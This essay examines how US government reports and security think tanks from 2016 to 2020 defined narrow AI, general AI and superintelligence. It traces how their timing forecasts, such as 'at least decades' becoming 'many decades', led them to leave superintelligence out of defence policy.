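# Narrow AI, General AI and the Exclusion of Superintelligence from Security Policy

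## The terms narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence designed for a specific task or area of application, such as recognising faces or translating text. General AI, usually called AGI (artificial general intelligence), is a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. A superintelligence far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Before 2023, defence ministries and security think tanks often used these terms to define the scope of their AI studies. Many wrote that they covered only narrow AI, that general AI was decades away, and that they could therefore leave superintelligence for later.

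Large language models (LLMs) then came into wide use. An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict text and that people can then instruct to do many tasks. LLMs did not fit the usual definition of narrow AI, because nobody had built them for a particular task. The early ones did not fit the definition of general AI either, because they were bad at, or incapable of, much of what people can do. Whether the old boundary was a sound choice of subject or a confusion depends partly on the technology and partly on the terms, whose meanings were less settled than one would think from the short definitions in policy documents.

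### One task, many tasks, every task

The image classifiers used on drone footage are a military example of narrow AI. Surveillance drones record far more video than analysts can watch, so a classifier, which is a program trained on pictures that people labelled by hand, checks each new frame. It returns a label from a fixed list (truck, building, person) with a score for how well the label fits, and an analyst looks at the frames that matter. If the air force later wants it to find boats, somebody normally has to collect and label pictures of boats and train the program again.

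A predictive maintenance program takes vibration readings, engine temperatures, flight hours and repair records from a fleet of helicopters, for example, and estimates the chance that a given part will fail within the next fifty hours of flight. Mechanics can then replace the part before it breaks. Neither this program nor the image classifier can use the other's data.

"Narrow" describes the breadth of a system, not how well it performs or how much damage it can do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs, 2017), a Dutch think-tank study with funding from the Netherlands defence ministry, kept to artificial narrow intelligence, which it defined as machine intelligence that "equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks". Its examples range from spam filters and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to the guidance systems of guns that shoot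 down incoming missiles. It also describes DART, a logistics planning program that American forces used in the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, claimed that DART alone had more than paid back thirty years of the agency's spending on AI.

De Spiegeleire and colleagues defined general AI as machine intelligence "meeting the full range of human performance across any task". Such a machine must do everything a person can do with their mind, and do it as well. This definition excludes broad but mediocre machines, such as the early LLMs. Training adjusts an LLM's internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well across a very large body of writing. The same model can then follow a user's typed instructions to translate an intercepted message, summarise a report or draft computer code, without separate training for each task. The usual name for one trained model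 that serves many tasks is "general-purpose model", though some laws use "foundation model". Neither term implies that the model matches people at all of those tasks.

Surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter standard than most definitions of general AI, so a predicted date for one may not apply to the other.

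### Strong and weak AI

Policy texts often use "weak AI" to mean narrow AI and "strong AI" to mean AGI. The philosopher John Searle had drawn the weak–strong distinction for a different purpose in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He used "weak AI" for the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things.

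Searle's test case was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger will answer no, although the story doesn't include this detail, and Schank's program could do the same with stories about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI held that the program understood the story.

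Searle replied with a thought experiment known as the Chinese room. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching symbols by their shape. By following the rules, he could give answers indistinguishable from a native speaker's without understanding any Chinese. He argued that a computer running the same rules has nothing more than he does, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

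The number of tasks a machine can do doesn't matter in this dispute. Schank's program was narrow by any policy definition, and people still made the strong claim for it. A machine could do every desk job in a defence ministry, and Searle would still deny that its program gave it a mind. He granted for the sake of argument that a machine's answers might be perfect, so his argument doesn't address what machines can do, which is mostly what a military planner needs to know. When policy writers use his labels "weak" and "strong" for narrow and general AI, readers can easily mistake doubts about machine minds for doubts about machine abilities.

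### How "artificial general intelligence" entered the vocabulary

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about war by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of goods atom by atom. Gubrud used the phrase for AI systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain. Such systems could learn general knowledge and reason from it, and could do almost any job in industry or the armed forces that had until then required a human mind. It mattered to him that they could replace people in running a factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence or planning a battle. They did not have to copy the brain or be conscious.

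Gubrud cared about machines replacing people because he thought people, more than materials or technology, had limited the scale of arms production and the pace of weapons development in the Cold War. People tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse. An arms industry that runs itself can start production when ordered, without delay or resistance, and two rivals of roughly equal strength would each feel pressure to begin the build-up first. Gubrud thought this problem would arise from advanced AI even if nanotechnology never worked.

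Gubrud based his timing on the roboticist Hans Moravec's extrapolations of computing power, in which computers would equal brains, for the same cost, "within a few decades". Many later security documents put general AI about as far away and left it out. Gubrud instead wanted states to agree on controls while they were at peace, because he expected that to be much easier than halting an arms race already under way.

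Other people spread the term. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalled that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". He asked friends for a less controversial title, and the AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Somebody pointed Goertzel to Gubrud's paper only some years later. Goertzel had considered "strong AI" but disliked it, because Searle had already given it a meaning and because its opposite, "weak", seemed a poor word for a chess player like Deep Blue. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had avoided the second problem by pairing "strong AI" with "narrow AI". The word "general" also drew on the "g factor" in psychology, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Temple University's guide to the subject, *Artificial General Intelligence*, dates the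 research field from Goertzel and Pennachin's book.

In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) described narrow AI as research aimed at creating programs for specific tasks, such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars. They used AGI to mean, "loosely speaking", systems that understand and control themselves to a reasonable degree, can solve many kinds of hard problems in different settings, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown to them when they were created. They conceded that general intelligence was "not a fully well-defined term".

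Goertzel and Pennachin's definition differs enough from Gubrud's that a system such as an LLM could meet one and not the other. Gubrud requires a system to be able to take over human work, but not to understand itself. Goertzel and Pennachin do not require it to match people at any particular task. They rejected the phrase "human-level intelligence" because human competence varies so much from task to task and is a poor measure of machines that work differently.

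The preface also classified research by its aim, whereas policy writers later classified machines by what they could do. A company trying to build AGI is therefore doing AGI research under the preface's approach, even though its current product may count as narrow under the later one. The White House reports of 2016 introduced the distinction between narrow and general AI into American policy, and several authors have since proposed replacing it with finer scales. The researchers who popularised the distinction had never agreed on exactly where general intelligence begins.

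### Superintelligence

The idea of superintelligence is older than the term AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

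By Good's definition, the machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it also surpasses them at designing machines. An intelligence explosion would also require each generation to gain enough design ability to outweigh the added difficulty of the next improvement, without the work stalling for lack of computer chips or experimental results. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that does not affect his reasoning about self-improvement.

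The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a much wider audience. In his short essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) first observed that humanity owes its dominant position on Earth to its brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper teeth. In his 2014 book of the same title, he defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, which excludes a chess computer such as Deep Blue. He distinguished three forms: a mind that works like a human one but much faster, a large collection of lesser minds that together outperform any existing system, and a mind that works at ordinary speed but thinks better. He argued that such a system could become far more powerful than humanity and that its makers might be unable to control it. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in *Futures*, found it markedly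 clearer and more rigorous than earlier work. Brundage later contributed to a RAND volume, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), whose title names the two subjects that Gubrud had connected in 1997.

The gap between general AI and superintelligence is a separate question from how far off general AI is. Gubrud expected hardly any gap. He thought a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would already have the advantage, because it would never tire and its owners could copy it without schooling each copy for twenty years. De Spiegeleire and colleagues reported that most experts expected superintelligence relatively quickly after AGI. If those experts are right, a government that waits for general AI before considering superintelligence will have little time to do so.

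Some military writing treats general AI and superintelligence as the same thing. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, opens its definition with "Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI)", and describes an intellect that greatly exceeds people in all relevant domains. It also gives "strong AI" as a synonym for AGI. This usage leaves no term for a machine that only matches people at every task, and a reader cannot tell whether a forecast for "AGI" refers to the arrival of that machine or of one that greatly exceeds people.

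### Scope, timing and priority

When security documents set superintelligence aside, they usually combined three claims. The scope claim is that the document deals with narrow AI only. The timing claim is that general AI is decades away. The priority claim is that general AI or superintelligence should therefore have little influence on present policy. An invented sentence shows how easily a text can slide from scope to priority:

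> This strategy addresses narrow AI; since general AI remains decades away, speculation about superintelligence should not distract from today's needs.

The words before the semicolon only state the strategy's subject, which is unobjectionable. The clause that begins with "since" is a forecast, though it reads like background. The last clause is advice to ministers about what to neglect. It also replaces general AI with superintelligence and calls the excluded matter "speculation" without giving grounds for that word. The sentence therefore moves from a choice of subject to a policy recommendation without an argument for it.

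Preparing for general AI may be a priority now even if the technology is probably decades away. Suppose experts put even odds on general AI within thirty years and a one-in-ten chance on it within ten, and that the necessary research, treaties and equipment take fifteen years to prepare. A government that puts off the work then runs at least a one-in-ten chance of being unprepared. Whether it should accept that risk depends on how bad the outcome would be and what early preparation costs, and an estimate of when general AI will arrive settles neither.

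De Spiegeleire and colleagues show that the inference was not necessary at the time. They reported that most experts expected AGI by mid-century and noted that this fell within the horizon of existing long-term defence planning. They advised small and medium-sized states to review whether their current force structure would hold up under general AI, and they saw superintelligence as a reason to rethink defence fundamentally. The futurist Jerome Glenn made a related complaint to the United Nations. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, he wrote that governments and bodies such as the European Union and the OECD had settled principles for narrow AI but paid little attention to the initial conditions for AGI. If those conditions determine how superintelligence turns out, as he believed, they should be set before general AI exists.

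The three claims call for different evidence. Checking a scope claim means reading the document to see whether it keeps to its declared subject, and asking whether "narrow" picks out a definite set of systems. That second question is a matter for conceptual argument and for the legal cases in which somebody had to classify an actual model. Expert surveys and experiments on whether one system could learn many tasks bear on the timing claim. The priority claim needs estimates of the stakes and of how long preparation takes. How security institutions acted after general-purpose models arrived is also relevant to the priority claim, because it gives some indication of how much adjustment they had left undone.

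## What United States government documents said from 2016 to 2022

The distinction between narrow and general AI entered American policy in October 2016, when the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science and technology policy across the executive branch. The council's subcommittee on machine learning and AI developed it after five public workshops and 161 responses to a request for information. Much of the report concerns civilian matters such as self-driving cars, schools and jobs, but the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Security Agency all had seats on the subcommittee. The Congressional Research Service later relied on the report when it briefed Congress on AI and national security.

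### The White House report of 2016

The council defined narrow AI as AI that "addresses specific application areas", such as strategic games, language translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. It defined general AI as "a notional future AI system" whose behaviour appears at least as intelligent as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks". The council wrote that a "broad chasm" seemed to separate the two, and that attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow solutions had made little progress.

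In a footnote, the council gave a technical reason for the chasm. It described Narrow AI as a set of separate problems that apparently each needed particular methods, so no single solution could be extended into general intelligence. This was a claim about the state of research in 2016, and new experiments could overturn it. The council's explanation of machine learning did not fit the claim closely. For example, a company that wants to catch fraudulent log-ins collects past log-ins, labels each one as fraudulent or genuine, and derives a rule for judging new ones. The same procedure can produce a program that labels photographs if it is given other data. The council called machine learning "a more general approach to finding solutions for many different problems". The method was general in 2016, although each trained model usually did one job.

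The council's definitions of narrow AI and general AI did not cover systems that fell between the two, as LLMs later did. This mattered little in 2016, when hardly any such systems existed, but when LLMs arrived, officials who relied on the report had no term for them.

The council stated its timing claim more strongly in the body of the report than in the cover letter. In the body, it wrote that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades", and presented this as the consensus of private-sector experts, with which its own Committee on Technology agreed. In the cover letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence in the next 20 years, or before late 2036. Their wording leaves some chance of an earlier date, which the wording in the body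 rules out, and governments often prepare for unlikely events.

The evidence for the consensus is thin. In a footnote to the claim, the council named no survey and wrote that expert opinion on the arrival of general AI ranged "from 2030 to centuries from now". Since 2030 was only fourteen years away, at least some experts expected general AI within the period in which Holdren and Smith thought it very unlikely. Sixteen pages later, the council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds on general AI by 2040. That date is compatible with "at least decades" only if "decades" means little more than two decades.

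In the rest of the footnote, the council warned against optimism. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. Early forecasts about machine translation were also far too optimistic. The council thought it "tempting but incorrect" to see a machine solve one task and imagine it had much broader abilities. In another footnote, it cited a review of 95 AI forecasts made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI about 20 years away.

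These mistaken forecasts were all too early, which is a reason to distrust early dates. But the council also cited a review of technology forecasts in general, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. That is as much a reason to doubt a confident "not for decades" as a confident "soon". The council had also reported a recent case in which AI improved faster than experts expected. On a popular image-recognition test, the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human rate of 5 percent.

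The council described the intelligence explosion that Good had proposed in 1965. It said it was far from certain that such an explosion was likely "or even possible", and that machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually after passing the human level. It associated the fear of losing control with science fiction and "some influential industry leaders", and the hope of safe, helpful machines with "many researchers". It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy".

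The council based this priority claim mainly on the argument that the government should adopt almost the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified, rather than on when superintelligence might arrive. It conveyed distance through the words "long-term" and "speculative". If the argument about policies fails, the conclusion would depend on the forecast alone, and the council never argued that the forecast was enough to support it.

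The council began the passage by saying that concerns about superintelligence should have little impact, but it ended with a weaker claim. It wrote that prudence called for some attention to harmful superintelligence, and that these concerns "should not be the main driver" of AI policy. A concern can have more than a little impact without being the main driver. A defence official could quote the first wording as a reason to do almost nothing, or the second as a reason to fund a research programme.

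In these passages, the council discussed general AI and gave its view of it, without declaring the subject outside its remit. Its executive summary, however, mentions neither general AI nor superintelligence. Someone who read only the cover letter and the summary would have learned that human-level machines were very unlikely within 20 years, but would have missed the wide range of expert opinion, the advice on priorities and most of the hedges.

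### The milestones the council wanted to watch

The council wanted the government to watch for signs that its forecast was wrong. It had asked researchers how officials could tell that general AI might be approaching, and reported three kinds of answer.

- Some researchers expected narrow systems to broaden gradually, until a single system covered many loosely defined tasks. One milestone would be a robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning.
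- Others expected separate methods to merge. The sign to look for would be a single method that handled a large group of applications which had previously needed several.
- Others thought that progress depended on particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, which means using what a program has learned from one task to learn another. A program trained to translate English into Spanish might then learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

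The transfer learning example is close to what LLMs later did, since one model can translate between many languages and write verse in several of them. The housecleaning robot is a much harder test for an LLM, which has no body. The answers therefore gave officials several things to check, and a system could pass one while failing another.

The council recommended that its AI subcommittee report regularly to senior officials on milestones and revise the list as knowledge advanced. It also wanted the government to follow progress in other countries, and wanted industry to tell the government when a milestone was likely to be reached soon. Most basic research was then open, but the council noted that competition might drive commercial laboratories towards secrecy and make progress harder to follow. It separately recommended steady growth in basic and long-term AI research, because private firms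 were unlikely to pay for it.

The council's advice was closer to watching and waiting than to ignoring superintelligence. Giving superintelligence low priority is easier to defend with this kind of monitoring, because a government that watches for warning signs can change its mind before superintelligence is developed, provided that the signs come early enough and somebody has the authority to act on them.

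### JASON's advice to the Pentagon

*Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* appeared in January 2017. It was a study by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the American government. The Pentagon's research and engineering office sponsored the study, which included general AI in its scope.

Unlike the White House report, which classified systems, JASON classified fields of research, much as Goertzel and Pennachin had done. It described AI as the work of computer scientists in areas such as computer vision, natural language processing and robotics, and AGI as a small area within AI that sought to build machines able to "perform any task that a human might do". Ordinary AI was "oriented around specific tasks", whereas researchers in AGI sought general cognitive abilities.

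Although some of the companies that enlarged LLMs had AGI as their goal, LLMs grew out of natural language processing, which JASON had listed among the ordinary areas of AI. JASON's arrangement could easily lead an official to expect general abilities to come from the people who called their work AGI research, and to judge the distance to general AI by that small group's progress. An official who watched only that group would have missed the language research that led to LLMs.

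JASON also associated AGI with purpose. According to a summary of the study by Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, in Secrecy News' *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success* (2017), JASON used AGI to mean a human-like ability to pursue long-term goals and behave purposively. JASON objected to the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapons" because "autonomy" can mean either freedom of will or following complicated rules in response to complicated sensor readings, which is better called "automatic". A drone that flies itself to a point chosen by an officer is autonomous only in the second sense. JASON wrote that existing weapons with such abilities were "not even a small step" towards machines that set their own goals.

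The point about "autonomy" usefully corrects loose talk about robot weapons, but it leaves the meaning of AGI unsettled, because being able to do any human task is different from setting one's own goals. A machine that met Gubrud's definition would change the balance of power between states whether or not it had its own goals. Evidence that no weapon sets its own goals is therefore a poor measure of how close machines are to doing all of a general staff's work.

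JASON responded to the businessman Elon Musk, who had called AI "our biggest existential threat". According to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, JASON replied that the supposed threats did not match the directions in which AI was advancing fastest, and came from "dire predictions about one small area of research", AGI. The study said most computer scientists considered such claims at best uninformed. This argument is based on what researchers were working on at the time, so it gives a reason to think the danger was not close, but leaves open whether AGI would be dangerous if someone built it.

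Press coverage made stronger claims than the study did. Motherboard's headline said that AI "won't threaten humanity", and ITPro titled its article *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*. The ITPro article also quotes the more limited statement behind its headline, that there were "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI to match the one in AI. A reader in January 2017 could accept that statement and still be unsure whether such a revolution would come within ten years.

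JASON's history of the field gave reason for such uncertainty. Secrecy News quotes JASON as writing that "broad and unforeseen successes" of multi-layer neural networks had "jolted" AI since 2010. If specialists had failed to foresee the largest recent advance in their field, the lack of visible signs of another was weak evidence that none was coming.

JASON also observed, in a passage quoted by Motherboard, that AI successes kept shifting the boundary between "existing AI and hoped-for AGI", and would continue to do so. The White House report had similarly noted that people think a problem needs AI until someone solves it, and then see the solution as routine. This makes progress towards general AI hard to measure, because AGI research will appear to stand still if people reclassify each new ability as ordinary AI as soon as a machine has it.

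JASON recommended that the Pentagon's portfolio in AGI "should be modest", because AGI was "not currently a rapidly advancing area of AI". It thought that using AI to augment human abilities was much more promising and deserved significant support. The advice on AGI would therefore lapse if the pace of research changed. JASON's first recommendation, which was about AI in general, was that the department should invest in the fastest-moving areas and keep a group of knowledgeable people to track them. This would have helped the Pentagon notice if AGI began to advance faster. JASON also thought it self-evident that AGI would be important to the Pentagon if it advanced significantly.

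JASON concentrated on existing systems and was critical of them. As Secrecy News reported, it called deep neural networks "almost unknowably intricate" and said they could fail in ways for which engineers had little intuition and even less established practice. It doubted that the usual methods of testing and verifying software would work on them, and considered this a serious problem for lethal systems, where someone has to answer for mistakes. The Pentagon could work on these problems immediately, which helps explain why competent advisers might recommend spending most of the money there, even without a forecast of when general AI would arrive.

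JASON said that all the briefings for its study were unclassified and that most came from academics, Motherboard reported. It was not briefed on the Pentagon's own development programmes. JASON was therefore better placed to describe university research in 2016 than to judge what large companies might do with much more computing power or what the government was doing in secret.

### How "at least decades" became "many decades"

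The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for members of Congress, published the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Hoadley and Lucas, 2018), its report R45178, on 26 April 2018. The report described how the military was using AI and what Congress might do about it. Daniel Hoadley was an Air Force officer on a fellowship at the Service. Kelley Sayler, an analyst there, later updated the text.

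In the background section of the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (21 November 2019 edition), Sayler stated that all current AI systems were narrow and that "Experts generally agree that it will be many decades" before the field develops general AI. Sayler's only source for the second claim was pages 7-9 of the 2016 White House report, which contain the passages on the broad chasm between narrow and general AI, the consensus of "at least decades" and the judgement on superintelligence.

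| | National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 | Congressional Research Service, November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the view | The "private-sector expert community", with the council's committee in agreement | "Experts generally agree" |
| Time until general AI | "at least decades" | "many decades" |
| What general AI must do | Match a person across "the full range of cognitive tasks" | Reach human-level intelligence across "a broad range of tasks" |
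| Range of expert opinion | 2030 to centuries away | Not given |

"At least decades" sets a minimum that two or three decades would satisfy, while "many decades" suggests a good deal longer. The group of experts also widened, from those in the private sector to experts in general. No new survey or experiment supports either change.

The change in the definition makes the forecast even bolder. A machine with human-level ability across a broad range of tasks is easier to build than one that matches people across the full range, so it should arrive earlier, or at least no later, yet the Service predicted that it would arrive later. The difference between the definitions became important with LLMs, because people could argue about whether an LLM had reached human level across a broad range of tasks when nobody could seriously claim that it had done so across all of them.

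The wording may be innocent. On page 7 of the White House report, the council was describing the past when it wrote that efforts to extend narrow AI had made little headway "over many decades of research". An author summarizing the page in one sentence could have accidentally applied the phrase to the future, or could have thought "many decades" a fair paraphrase of "at least decades".

The phrase "many decades" was in the first edition of the Congressional Research Service report, in April 2018, and remained in the January 2019 edition. The 2018 edition also gave game playing, image recognition and self-driving vehicles as examples of narrow AI, and all three are among the four examples in the White House report. This suggests that Hoadley and Lucas were working from the same page that Sayler later cited in a footnote.

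The Congressional Research Service did update other parts of the background section. In January 2019 it replaced self-driving vehicles with "navigation" in the list of examples. By November it had added new figures for venture capital investment in AI ($8 billion in 2018) and the Pentagon's unclassified AI spending ($927 million for the 2020 fiscal year), and had moved the start of AI research from 1956 back to the 1940s. Both revisions kept the forecast. Most readers wanted to know about weapons and budgets, and an author with limited time has little reason to recheck a sentence that few people dispute.

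Repetition like this can make a claim look better supported than it is. The Congressional Research Service report took the forecast from the White House report, which attributed it to a consensus without citing a source for that consensus. A congressional aide who found the forecast in both reports might reasonably count two authorities.

The November 2019 edition's section on issues for Congress covered funding, acquisition rules, autonomous weapons, foreign investment, data policy and intellectual property, but raised no question about general AI. The Service's treatment of general AI was therefore limited to a claim about its timing. That omission is understandable in a briefing on current military uses. The Service did not tell Congress to disregard general AI, but a reader could take the omission as advice to do so.

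Elsewhere, the report discussed loss of human control in connection with speed. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service thought that AI could accelerate combat until machines acted faster than people could decide. Others forecast that people would one day make only the strategic decisions, while AI systems planned and carried out everything at the tactical level. Neither possibility requires a superintelligence. The Service discussed these speculative and alarming prospects, so an aversion to speculation does not explain why it gave general AI so little space.

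The Congressional Research Service's next update of *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020), dated 10 November 2020, opens with nearly the same summary as the previous year's edition. Other official writing from that autumn also separated narrow from general AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, written for CNA, a research centre that works for the Navy, Ilachinski (2020) again classed existing systems as narrow AI and distinguished them from AGI. He also found no consensus between academic researchers and the Defense Department on what AI meant. The Office of Management and Budget explicitly limited its memorandum on the regulation of AI, M-21-06, to narrow AI.

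### The Pentagon's first AI strategy

The Pentagon wrote its first AI strategy in 2018 as a classified document and published a summary in February 2019. Myron Hohil of the Army's Armaments Center quoted the strategy in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing he gave in September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT. According to Hohil (2023), the strategy directed the department to "accelerate the adoption of AI" and create "a force fit for our time".

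A plan to speed up adoption focuses on products that exist or soon will. To carry it out, the Pentagon needs to know which programs work, who will maintain them and how to buy them, but it does not need to define general AI or forecast when it will arrive. The Pentagon could therefore limit its efforts to narrow AI in practice without making any of the three claims.

The institutions that the Pentagon and Congress set up around the strategy had similar aims. Defense Media Network wrote that the new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was to bring AI technologies "into operational use". Its first major project was Maven, which used image-recognition programs to find hostile activity in drone footage. Congress also ordered a plan for developing and fielding AI, guidance on its ethical and legal use, and an assessment of militarily relevant AI, and it created a National Security Commission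 on Artificial Intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the commission's interim report of November 2019 recommended work on research, military applications, talent, the protection of American technology and international cooperation. None of these headings mentioned general AI, though they could include it.

Congress had also told the secretary of defense to produce a definition of artificial intelligence by August 2019. In November the Congressional Research Service reported that the government still had no official one. Officials were dividing AI into narrow and general kinds before they had agreed on what AI was. They still bought image classifiers, but the lack of a definition made it harder to tell which future systems a strategy for "AI" would cover.

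### Published words and private expectations

These documents show what government bodies were willing to publish and how a sentence moved from one text to another, but they are weaker evidence of what officials believed. Twenty departments and agencies and seven White House offices had representatives on the council's AI subcommittee. A text from so large a group contains wording that its members could accept, and some of them may have expected general AI much sooner or much later than the report's forecast. Holdren and Smith signed the report's introductory letter, which contains the phrase "very unlikely", but the letter is a public position and may differ from what they would say in private.

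It is equally hard to tell how much the documents influenced decisions. A Pentagon spokesperson told Motherboard that the department carefully considered all of JASON's reports when making investment decisions. Aftergood described the reports as often influential but "purely advisory", and said they served as a "reality check" that helped officials judge what was possible. Neither statement establishes whether the Pentagon followed the study's advice on AGI.

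Spending would be better evidence of priorities than written statements, but the defence budget did not show whether the Pentagon had the modest AGI portfolio that JASON had recommended. The Congressional Research Service found that the budget had no separate line for AI of any kind. The Pentagon spread its AI research money across generally titled headings, such as the one for modernising high-performance computing, and across larger systems with AI components. Members of Congress could not have found the department's spending on general AI in the published tables.

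## How think tanks and allied governments drew the line

Security think tanks had much the same readers and vocabulary as the White House and the Congressional Research Service, but they disagreed about what the terms implied. A Dutch team advised defence ministries to start thinking about superintelligence. A team at RAND, an American research organisation, assessed the Pentagon's readiness for AI without settling on a definition of AI.

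Four studies from 2017 to 2020 are similar enough in purpose to compare point by point. De Spiegeleire and colleagues wrote for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, and Ilachinski wrote for CNA. *Artificial Intelligence* (Scharre and Horowitz 2018), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained AI terminology to policymakers. Congress ordered the fourth study, which RAND carried out. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues 2019) is the full report, and the table lists the short version, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues 2021).

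| | De Spiegeleire and colleagues, 2017 | Scharre and Horowitz, 2018 | Tarraf and colleagues, 2021 | Ilachinski, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Three tiers: narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence | Narrow AI has expertise in one domain; general AI could apply it "more broadly" | None; technologies "under the AI umbrella" | Narrow AI does well-defined tasks; general AI "matches or exceeds" people on general intellectual tasks |
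| Reason for the scope | Covers all three tiers, because defence planners look decades ahead | Existing systems are narrow and fail outside their intended setting | Flexibility; the choice of technologies lay outside the team's mandate | People mistake narrow AI for general AI |
| Date for general AI | Even odds by 2040 | None in the definition; "hypothetical future" systems | None | "At best, decades off", and perhaps never |
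| Source for the date | A survey of four groups of experts | None | None | A survey from 2012 with a median of 2040 |
| Superintelligence | Discussed; ministries should start work on it | Machine takeover appears in the preface as a theme of science fiction | Not mentioned | Not separated from general AI in the definition |

These four studies were hand-picked, so they cannot show how common each approach was. Three are American, all are in English, and well-known institutes attract more notice than obscure ones. The study by De Spiegeleire and colleagues still refutes the idea that all security writers before 2023 set superintelligence aside. Measuring how many did so would require listing every publication on AI from a fixed group of institutes over a fixed period and asking the same five questions of each.

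De Spiegeleire and colleagues described the body of public writing on military AI as fairly small and "remarkably conventional", and said that most of it dealt with narrow AI that helps existing forces do their existing jobs. They gave no count, and they were promoting a new approach, which gave them some reason to see other work as conventional. But they had read widely (their bibliography fills more than 25 pages), and they made this judgement before anyone knew how LLMs would turn out.

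### The Hague Centre's grid

De Spiegeleire and colleagues arranged the options for a small or medium-sized country in a grid. The columns were narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence. The rows, from narrowest to broadest, were the armed forces, the defence ministry, every part of government concerned with security, and an "ecosystem" of outside partners. Most existing work fell in one cell, narrow AI for the armed forces.

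De Spiegeleire and colleagues looked beyond that cell partly for financial reasons. They expected the United States and China to spend heavily on narrow military AI, and thought a smaller country would do better to watch the leaders and buy from them when a good opportunity came up. For a Dutch planner, then, narrow military AI was the expensive part of the field and the one where the Netherlands had least to add. They thought small and medium-sized powers might be well placed to start an international effort on controlling superintelligence, and that the subject might also help open talks with China and Russia.

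The authors, who admitted they were not technical specialists in AI, had a low opinion of long-range forecasts. They described two possible futures, one in which the AI boom would end in another "winter" of lost funding and slow progress, as earlier booms had, and one in which AI would reach a tipping point and improve explosively. They listed events that could slow the work, such as limits on computer hardware or a public backlash, and others that could speed it up, such as a demonstration impressive enough to set off a race like the one that followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957.

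Despite these doubts, they used a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which the median expert gave even odds that machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person by 2040. That is an easier standard than the authors' own definition of general AI, which covers any task. Besides the planning horizon, they pointed to the expected life of some expensive equipment that their armed forces were about to receive. A warship that enters service in 2020 may still be at sea in 2040. The argument works as long as general AI could plausibly arrive before the navy scraps the ship.

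### The same year in CNA's paper

Ilachinski also had a median prediction of 2040, from a survey at the 2012 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. He concluded that general AI was "at best, decades off". When his paper appeared in October 2020, 2040 was about 20 years away, and roughly half of the survey's predictions were for earlier dates. "At best" implies that the survey's median was the earliest reasonable date.

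The survey was also eight years old, whereas over 70 percent of the more than 150 reviews of AI research that Ilachinski drew on dated from 2019 or later. He cited it from a paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to*, to support a date for the arrival of general AI. De Spiegeleire and colleagues cited a later printing of the same paper to warn against trusting such dates, because it concluded that expert predictions contradict one another and look no different from those of non-experts.

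Ilachinski had a better argument, based on the state of the technology. He wrote that researchers agreed there was "no clear path" to general AI with the algorithms of 2020, and cited two 2019 books, one by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis and one by Melanie Mitchell. His example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It could not play chess, and it would need retraining if the Go board gained a single row.

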